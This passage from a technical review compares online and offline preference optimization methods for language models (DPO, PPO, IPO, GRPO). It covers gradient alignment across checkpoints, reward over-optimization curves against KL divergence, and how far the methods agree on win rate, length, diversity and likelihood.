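If the paper's explanation is right, much of the gap between online and offline training has a cause other than early stopping. With a limited dataset, the two methods would find different policies even if both converged. Only unlimited data would remove the difference, so training for longer would be a poor way to close the gap.

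### Gradients from the first checkpoint to the last

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, asked whether each training step moves a model towards the responses it will eventually give. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and with PPO, then collected the finished models' most likely answers to a separate set of prompts. At each checkpoint θ_t, they computed

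G_t = ∇L_final(θ_t) · ∇L_train(θ_t)

where L_train is the training loss and L_final is the average negative log-probability of the finished model's answers. If G_t is positive, a small gradient step makes those answers more likely.

G_t stayed positive throughout for DPO, but stayed close to zero and slightly negative for PPO. Wang and colleagues interpret this as DPO moving toward a stable target while PPO explores. If so, an early DPO checkpoint would be on its way to the final responses, whereas an early PPO checkpoint might be little help in predicting where the run will end.

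The PPO result is harder to interpret than the DPO one. A dot product can be small because the gradients are short, even if they point the same way, and this one leaves out the rescaling that optimizers such as Adam apply. If every step had made the final answers less likely, PPO could not have made them more likely overall. Either their probability rose little, or the dot product doesn't capture part of how PPO reached them.

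Even DPO's steady progress came from different sources at different times. At first, the upward push on preferred responses made the final answers more likely, while the downward push on rejected responses made them less likely. From about step 3,500, both pushes made the final answers more likely, but after about step 5,500 the upward push made them less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was by then overfitting to the preferred responses, while the downward push moved probability to other responses that were already likely.

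A push that opposes the final answers can still be useful. Removing the downward push for the first 3,000 steps, or the upward push after step 6,000, lowered win rates or made training less stable. Since either change also leads to a different final model, a developer can't use G_t to decide which parts of the loss to remove.

### When quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed that offline methods over-optimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method.

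As KL from the reference grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single epoch, and their KL kept growing after that. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and was the first to deteriorate. IPO generally reached a lower KL than DPO at the same β, and under IPO the largest model's win rate declined little or not at all.

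The formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. With d for the square root of the KL, it is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more than this exact shape.

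Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in win rate to how little the offline loss constrains the policy. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor reward accuracy predicted the win rate well, so a developer can't use these measures to find where it peaks. The win rate rose and then fell as preferred responses became less likely. Some drop in their likelihood therefore accompanied the improvement, but this doesn't prove that the improvement required it.

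Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted log(π/π_ref) best in small models and in runs with a small KL from the reference. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't prevent win rate from declining.

Newer experiments also found the decline but did not confirm its timing. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reports that DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every base model tested. With the paper's alternative, an ensemble of policies each trained on part of the data, the win rate levelled off instead. The ensemble needed two or three policies, and adding more made some models worse because each policy then had less data.

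*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights each offline example to correct for the difference between the dataset and the current policy's responses. Over two epochs of summarization with a weak KL penalty, the reweighting kept the policy much closer to the reference model and avoided over-optimization. But when the researchers varied the limit on the weights, the setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL, so moving further from the reference model does not by itself make a model worse.

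### Agreement beyond win rates

Studies report other properties of tuned models less consistently than win rates. Lanchantin and colleagues, for instance, found that chat responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. Responses to mathematics problems sometimes became drastically shorter when the researchers kept the reference fixed and trained faster.

The researchers also measured diversity as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, with DPO as well as GRPO. It didn't fall in the offline run, but they measured it there on responses the current model hadn't generated, so they could have missed a decline.

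The table summarizes how far methods agree on each property, including some evidence from runs without full tuning:

| Property | Do the methods agree? |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Mostly, among offline methods with the same type of loss. Online methods usually do better than offline ones. |
| KL from the reference | Not in general. IPO usually moved less than DPO at the same β, although the tuned methods had similar curves of win rate against KL on some tasks. |
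| Response length | Unclear. Length changed in opposite directions on different tasks, and many benchmark scores adjust for it. |
| Diversity | Online DPO and GRPO both lost entropy in mathematics. There is no comparable measurement for offline DPO. |
| Probability of preferred responses | No. It often falls in offline DPO, but it did not fall substantially in online and semi-online DPO on mathematics. |
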